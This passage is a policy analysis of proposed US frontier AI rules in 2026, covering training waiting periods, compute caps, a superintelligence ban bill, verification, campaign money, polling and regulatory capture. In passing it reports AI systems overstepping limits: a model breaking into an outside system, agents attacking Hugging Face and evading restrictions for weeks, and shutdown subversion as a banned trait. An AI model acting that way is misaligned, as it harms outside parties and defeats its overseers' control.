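Parekh notes that the second and fifth principles together would come close to a licence to train. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could stop training only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei's agency could act earlier, on the ground that a model's abilities had outgrown its safeguards.

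Anthropic has voluntarily begun a shorter version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, although safety and security teams may use it. The company has pushed back pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November until at least January. It has also delayed some launches while it improves the filters that catch misuse, and it is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work.

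Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no security incident prompted Anthropic to delay training. The company acted before any new embarrassment, which is rare for voluntary restraint. But the trial delay is less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose, and the company can end it at any time.

### How much time a wait would buy

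Suppose a developer needs eight months to build its next model with the AI it has now, and each new model doubles the speed of research. During a waiting period, the developer keeps working with its older model.

| | No wait | Half-month wait | 2.5-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new model | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Second | 4 months | 4.25 months | 5.25 months |
| Third | 2 months | 2.25 months | 3.25 months |
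| Fourth | 1 month | 1.25 months | 2 months |
| Total | 15 months | 15.75 months | 18.5 months |

A wait delays the developer by about half its length, because research continues at half speed with the older model. A wait in the middle of Amodei's range would delay the fourth model by three and a half months, and a wait like Anthropic's would delay it by about three weeks. The proportional effect grows as research accelerates. The longer wait adds less than a third to the time needed for the second model but doubles the time needed for the fourth.

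Lifland's more detailed forecasting model gives similar results. It predicts that a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every small improvement starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Delaying a pretraining run by six weeks would gain only two or three days, since the company's other research continues. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high, and the model assumes that AI will soon automate its own development, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

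Some critics think this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that six generations with a 14-day wait each would gain only 84 days, even if research stopped completely during each wait. Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do.

A wait of a few months could still be useful if people found faults in that time. Two incidents in 2026 suggest that two weeks is too short. Anthropic discovered in August that one of its models had broken into an outside system in January, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about six weeks after staff first saw the agents' message board. A wait of 60 to 90 days would have covered the six weeks at OpenAI but not the seven months at Anthropic.

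The wording of the law would matter too. If the wait applied only to a "significantly" more capable model, a developer could make ten small improvements and never trigger it. An agency would also have to decide what counts as improving future models. That could be difficult because a tool that finds errors in training code, for example, helps both the safety team and the capabilities team.

### Limiting computing power or ability

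Amodei considered two broader ways to slow frontier AI development. The government could cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could stop models that pass an ability threshold without adequate safeguards. He is open to both but prefers thresholds because they give companies a reason to build safer technology, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). He suggested that Congress could let a federal centre decide when to impose a halt.

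Lifland prefers to cap the number of chips a developer can use for research. For example, if a developer owned a million chips and used half of them for research, a law could limit research to 100,000 and leave the other 900,000 for serving customers. This would slow research while letting the public keep using chatbots, and no official would have to judge whether a model was safe. But the cap would be the same for careful and reckless companies.

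A threshold rewards developers for being careful only if someone can measure how careful they are. The Institute for Security and Technology expects agreed tests to take years to develop, so for now an agency could enforce a cap more reliably than a threshold. Thresholds would be the better tool if testing improved.

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a third proposal, for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would raise these limits as they proved their safeguards. Parekh notes that they did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement. The limits would also be hard to define without a reliable way to measure AI's abilities.

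### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely.

The first reason is a strong argument against a pause by the United States alone, but it doesn't apply to a pause that China also observed. A pause on frontier development would postpone real benefits, but doctors and companies could still use existing models, many of which they have barely begun to exploit.

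The disagreement is mostly about the third reason. Amodei thinks good decisions can make the risks very small. Lifland replies that this would take many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. Nobody can show who is right, since nobody has yet built such a system or a method for proving one safe. Anyone who expects the problem to take ten years rather than one should want a pause or a ban instead of a waiting period.

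### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the strictest proposal in Congress on September 23. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as artificial superintelligence if it could "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system would also qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

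The bill would work in several stages:

- It would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI.
- Development of the most advanced AI below that level would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.
- After the pause, companies would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system.
- Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, as Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports.
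- The United States would seek international agreements to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

The ban also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits, on the theory that the law should stop a dangerous system before it is complete. One such trait, according to Common Dreams, is the ability to subvert a shutdown command.

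Critics object that the definitions would cover existing products. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The objection is a good one, because frontier models already match skilled people at programming, mathematics and many other tasks, which a prosecutor could call a broad range. OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions for weeks, so a court might decide that they could subvert a shutdown too. A developer could face prison for continuing to run a model that millions of people use every day.

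The sponsors could reduce this problem by raising the standard from AI that matches people to AI that far exceeds them, and by having the new department specify which abilities are banned and how to test for them. The bill would then have the same measurement problem as any other law based on ability, and a mistake would be more serious because the penalty is prison.

Another weakness is that the bill's supporters can only guess how long the pause would last, because that would depend on how quickly officials built a new department. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. If a president signed the bill in July 2027 and the Department of Artificial Intelligence worked at the same speed, the pause would last until January 2030.

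Sanders has also tried to slow AI by introducing the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the Senate in March 2026, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Inspectors could enforce this easily because construction sites are hard to hide. But developers could keep training models in existing data centres, while hospitals and banks that wanted more computing for ordinary work would have to wait.

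Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Outside Congress, a 2025 open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence drew more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Its signers would lift the moratorium only with strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence was safe.

### A ban on AI that builds AI

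In November, Casar said a narrower ban covering only recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. Such a ban would restrict something companies do, so officials would not need to measure how intelligent a model was. It would also leave existing products on sale.

A ban on using AI to improve AI would be hard to define. Banning every such use would outlaw the daily work of engineers at every leading company. If the ban covered only self-improvement with no human involved, a company could easily evade it by paying one employee to approve each step without understanding it.

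A workable ban might require named staff to be able to explain each major change to a model before its training continues. An evaluator could question those staff and read the experiment records. That would slow research to a speed people could follow, which is the purpose of the ban. Companies could go faster by making their models' work easier to understand.

### How officials could check

Training a frontier model takes many chips in a few places. The 29,000 chips in this report's first example, with their servers and cooling, would draw about 40 megawatts for 100 days, as much as roughly 33,000 American homes. Satellite images can show data centres of that size, and power companies know who buys the electricity. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so governments could also count the chips as they leave the factory and require owners to register them.

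In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a detailed plan for an agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American legal threshold, and require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. A secret cluster of 16 such chips would take about five years to reach the training limit. Scher and his colleagues admit that better training methods could weaken the plan, and that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

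Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for, because the same chips can answer customers' questions or run a forbidden experiment. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model's weights and that developers hand over records of the training. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the training and check whether they got the same weights. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a frontier data centre whose owner is trying to cheat.

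How well officials could enforce a limit therefore depends on what it restricts:

| Limit | What an inspector would look for | How easy it would be to hide a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No new data centres | Buildings and power lines | Very hard |
| Cap on the size of training runs | Large clusters and their records | Hard today, easier as training becomes cheaper |
| Cap on computing for research | What each group of chips is doing | Easier, because research can look like ordinary use |
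| Waiting period | Which model researchers used, and for what | Easy without someone inside the company |

The lower rows are less of a problem within the United States than they look. Embedded evaluators could read a company's access logs, employees could report violations, and prosecutors could demand documents. A company would have trouble keeping a forbidden research programme secret from its staff, hundreds of whom signed the July letter. None of these measures would work in China without its government's consent.

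### Would rivals stop too?

A federal law would bind all American developers equally but leave Chinese ones free to continue. Parekh cites Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

The usual reply is that the United States can use part of its lead to work on safety. In the earlier table, a wait of two and a half months delayed the fourth model by three and a half months. That delay would use up about a third to just over half of the lead, which the country could absorb once. A pause until January 2030 would last several times as long as the lead.

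Slowing American companies would have a smaller downside if it also slowed Chinese ones. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that it would, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This is probably true of companies that follow the frontier closely, but the effect weakens as they catch up and make more discoveries of their own.

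Washington could also lengthen the lead by restricting chips. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills for this purpose, the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The last, Senator Cotton's chip-tracking bill, could later help inspectors verify an agreement, but tighter controls may also make China less willing to sign one.

Lifland would take a bigger gamble by having the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. The United States would resume research, as slowly as it safely could, only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. But China would have a reason to prolong the talks while it caught up. A pause with a published end date, such as three months after it began, would limit how much of its lead the United States could lose, though it would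 also put less pressure on the negotiators.

So far the US and Chinese governments have discussed AI but not the pace of its development, at least in public. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his second essay. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement.

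These contacts show that both governments are willing to discuss the danger, which weakens the claim that China would never cooperate. But they are not evidence that China would accept limits, since both countries can promise to keep humans in control and still race to build the strongest model.

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that rival countries can take a long time to move from a hotline to limits on weapons. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972. They could do so partly because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, so neither had to trust the other or admit its inspectors. The Soviet Union also signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972, but that treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet government secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

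A speed limit on AI research resembles the biological weapons ban because satellites could detect almost no sign of a violation. A limit on very large data centres is more like the missile agreement. The United States and China could begin by declaring every AI data centre above a certain size and checking each other's lists by satellite, which would not slow either country's AI development.

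## Who has pushed for and against these proposals, and does industry support mean capture?

Congress faces pressure over these proposals from alliances that cut across both parties and the AI industry. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a major donor to a political network that wants light regulation, but in November he and Sam Altman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Anthropic funds a group that wants stronger safeguards. Critics on the right and some safety campaigners accuse the company of trying to shape the rules for its own benefit.

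### Who wants what

| Group | What it mostly wants | What complicates the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Safety groups | Audits, blocking powers and, for some, a halt to the most advanced work | They disagree about whether to give up state laws in return for federal ones |
| Labour, consumer and child-safety groups | Protection against lost jobs, unsafe products and harmful chatbots | Many rely on state laws, so they resist preemption |
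| The White House | One light national standard | It also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June |
| Technology investors | A federal law that overrides the states and adds few duties | They fund candidates in both parties |
| Frontier developers | No common position | Their leaders finance opposing campaigns |
| Republicans who reject federal override | Freedom for states to regulate | Some of them also oppose new federal duties |

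Labour unions and consumer advocates strongly opposed the three-year freeze on state laws in the June draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Conservatives such as Chip Roy also rejected preemption. Blocking a federal law is much easier than passing one, because such opponents can defeat a bill together without agreeing on what should replace it.

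Still, some members of Congress have tried to assemble a majority. U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) describes a letter that seven Democrats and three Republicans sent to House leaders after the attack on Hugging Face. They demanded urgent action and pointed out that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills.

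### Where the money came from

Much of the campaign money passed through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

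Public First launched a few months later to oppose it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems to, because money for advocacy can free other donors' money for campaigns.

The groups that wanted stricter rules spent more on the elections. Based on federal filings up to November 6, Gage puts their spending at $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million for the investors' side. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The totals differ, presumably because the trackers count somewhat different groups.

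Neither total is complete, partly because campaign filings treat advertisements that promote a policy without urging a vote differently from those that back a candidate. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026) reports that Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules.

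Companies also pay lobbyists to influence officials directly. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending roughly $3 million on federal lobbying, and Meta reported about $26 million. Meta's total covers many issues, including children's privacy and tax, and the disclosures don't show how much any company spent on a particular frontier AI bill.

### What the money bought

The most expensive contest was the June primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, sought the Democratic nomination. Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, 42% of their primary spending. Leading the Future attacked Bores and Public First backed him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, so the investors' money helped nominate another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety, the issue they wanted to suppress.

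There is little sign that the campaign frightened other legislators, which is another way it could have succeeded. Since June, members of both parties have proposed more AI legislation, including the FRONTIER Act, although the summer's break-ins probably explain much of that. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

The industry then grew cautious. By late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. One exception was South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the AI and cryptocurrency super PACs backed winners in safe races, but most of their money in competitive races went to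 losing candidates.

On the other side, Gage reports that two populist groups campaigned against 11 candidates, all of whom lost. That record is less impressive than it looks, because Democrats did well across the country and the groups chose which races to enter. Most Republicans in close races lost regardless of which side of the AI industry had backed them, which suggests that the national swing mattered more than either network's money.

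Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Chow (2026) says in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. But a voter may oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills, and have no opinion about how government should test frontier models.

### What the polls measure

An NBC exit poll cited by Gage has the same problem. It found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined the two. The Pew Research Center, Gallup and the Future of Life Institute asked about rules more directly in earlier surveys. Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict rules.

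| Pollster | Sample and date | What it asked, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 5,410 US adults, August 2024 | Are you more worried that government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
| Gallup | 3,128 US adults, April–May 2025 | Should government keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or speed up AI even if that means fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% speed up |
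| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | When, if ever, should companies develop superhuman AI? | 64% only once proven safe, or never |

These majorities are large and predate the break-ins. In October 2026 AP-NORC reported that most adults think AI is developing too fast. The Gallup result is the most useful for lawmakers because the question included a trade-off. But "more slowly" could mean a delay of a week or ten years, and people who would accept a week may not accept a decade.

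Support can fall sharply when a pollster describes the costs vividly. In July and August 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that between 59% and 70% of Californians supported SB 1047, the safety bill that Newsom later vetoed. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against after respondents heard that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines and that jobs might leave the state. That wording was unfair, since the bill covered developers who spent over $100 million training a model. Still, the gap shows that many people had no firm opinion of the bill and that opponents could win them over with frightening advertising.

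A better poll would describe a realistic drawback, such as waiting three months for a new model or paying $5 more a month for a chatbot. Until pollsters ask such questions, legislators can safely conclude that the public wants some federal rules, but not that it would accept licensing or a pause.

### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

From January 2027, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote. The new chairs will also be able to summon executives and subpoena documents without the president's signature. A committee could demand the OpenAI records that California's attorney general says the company has not handed over.

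Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that the White House may not welcome Democrats' AI bills. Democrats would need many Republican votes to override a veto, which takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democratic leaders could attach AI rules to a defence or spending bill that Trump wants to sign, but most such bills would still need 60 votes in the Senate.

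Even if a law were signed, Trump's appointees would carry it out until January 2029. Democrats who distrust the administration therefore have a reason to write fixed duties into the statute and let state attorneys general enforce them, instead of leaving the important decisions to the commerce secretary.

Democrats also disagree with one another. Bernie Sanders, who votes with them, wants to ban superintelligence, while Trahan wants audits. Leading the Future has a Democratic arm as well as a Republican one, so a Democrat who favours light rules can seek funding from it.

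### What would count as capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules that should restrain an industry end up serving it. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation themselves, partly to keep competitors out. American aviation became a standard example. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states from 1938 until the late 1970s, and it admitted no new major carriers in that time.

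But a company may want a good law for selfish reasons. In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, described how bootleggers and Baptists both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists had moral reasons, and the bootleggers liked having no legal competition one day a week. You can't judge whether the ban was a good idea by who supported it. And if Congress rejected every rule that an AI company endorsed, a company could block a bill by endorsing it.

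Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Someone who alleges capture should show what the public interest required, that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately caused that shift. For frontier AI, good evidence would include a company lobbying in private for weaker rules than it supports in public, legislators copying text the company wrote, or duties that burden small rivals without making anyone safer. A donation or an endorsement alone would not be enough.

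### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion of damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

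Those numbers match California's definition of catastrophic risk. Critics objected more to how the draft would work. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it | The commerce secretary, with court review later |
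| Who may evaluate the largest developers | Evaluators that register and certify themselves | Evaluators that Commerce licenses |
| Can Commerce set standards? | No | Yes |
| Effect on states | Overrides their frontier safety laws and stops them suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Bars new state duties on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures |

Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act appears to allow this too, so payment alone does not make Anthropic's draft the weaker of the two. Payment is more dangerous without licensing, because a developer could hire the cheapest and least demanding evaluator, and officials would have no licence to withdraw. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to be the cheapest and least demanding.

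Requiring a judge's approval is easier to defend, because any company would want protection from another order like the June export-control letter. But under the draft, the court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the court would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge might consider that harm anyway, but a law meant to prevent catastrophes ought to require it.

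The draft also barred other agencies from suspending a model, so officials could have had fewer ways to stop a dangerous one than they have today. Because Commerce could not update the rules and states could not exceed them, only a new act of Congress could have corrected a mistake. Hashim did say the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

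### How Anthropic answered

At first, an Anthropic spokesperson defended the text, saying it represented the "sensible policies" the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Within days Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas written as a bill, and that some newer ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay, were not ready. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that when a company circulates a bill, people take it to be asking for that bill to become law, and that this one was a poor starting point for negotiation.

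Amodei went further in a post on X, which 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026) reported and translated on December 7. He admitted that Anthropic should not have presented the document as what looked like a complete bill and that its preemption clause was too broad. He denied that the company had given up on strict rules and wrote that it would support all five elements of his November essay, with federal law serving mainly as a minimum for the states.

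By Carpenter and Moss's test, the draft is fairly good evidence that Anthropic tried to weaken federal rules. In June Amodei had publicly proposed that government authorize and inspect private testers, but the draft let the testers certify themselves. Anthropic introduced that difference, which favoured developers. One possible innocent explanation is that the company thought only a modest bill could pass, but the FRONTIER Act already had stronger terms and sponsors from both parties. The evidence does not show capture, because there is no sign that Congress adopted the text.

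Anthropic had influenced a bill in this direction before. TechCrunch reported that in August 2024 California legislators took the company's advice and amended SB 1047 so that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI opposed it. Amodei describes his company's approach to such bills as pragmatic. This approach can save a bill that would otherwise fail, but it can also weaken one that would have passed anyway.

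### Opposite accusations

David Sacks has accused Anthropic of almost the reverse. In October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser, he said the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that damaged start-ups. Axios reported that he also called Amodei's November 2026 plan regulatory capture. Others on the right were also unimpressed, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

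Amodei answered the first charge by pointing out that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts smaller companies from most of its requirements. He added that many start-ups are Anthropic's customers, so hurting them would make no sense. The waiting period in his November plan would probably set back the leading developer most, because a rival further behind could keep working while the leader waited.

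Sacks's suspicion fits licensing better. A new company might need a permit to train its first frontier model, while established developers would have more lawyers and a record of past approvals. Amodei's plan, which comes close to a licence to train, could disadvantage new companies in this way even if he doesn't intend it. Congress could check for this by recording how long new and established developers each wait for a decision.

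Anthropic's shares rose sharply on the day its CEO published the plan, according to Nitzberg (2026), in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*. One day's trading in a newly listed stock can't show whether investors were reacting to the essay or to other news that day, so the rise doesn't establish what a believer in capture might claim, that investors expected the rules to help the company.

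The leaked draft is poor evidence for Sacks's version of capture. Rules keep rivals out only if they are expensive to follow, and safety campaigners attacked this draft for being too easy to follow.

The November statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, was more about Anthropic's conduct than its lobbying. It said the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and concluded that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The center counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. The signers shared a distrust of Anthropic but did not agree on policy. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

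Anthropic usually answers that stopping alone would leave the frontier to less careful companies. Amodei also argues that AI can be the best defence against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. Both claims may be true, but they also justify what the company would want to do for commercial reasons, so they can't show whether safety or commercial interest is the stronger motive.

Anthropic's choices in Congress will be more informative. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has tougher provisions on evaluators, corrective orders and state law than Anthropic's draft. If the company endorses the full text and its lobbyists do not ask for weaker terms, it will have acted on the promise Amodei made in December.
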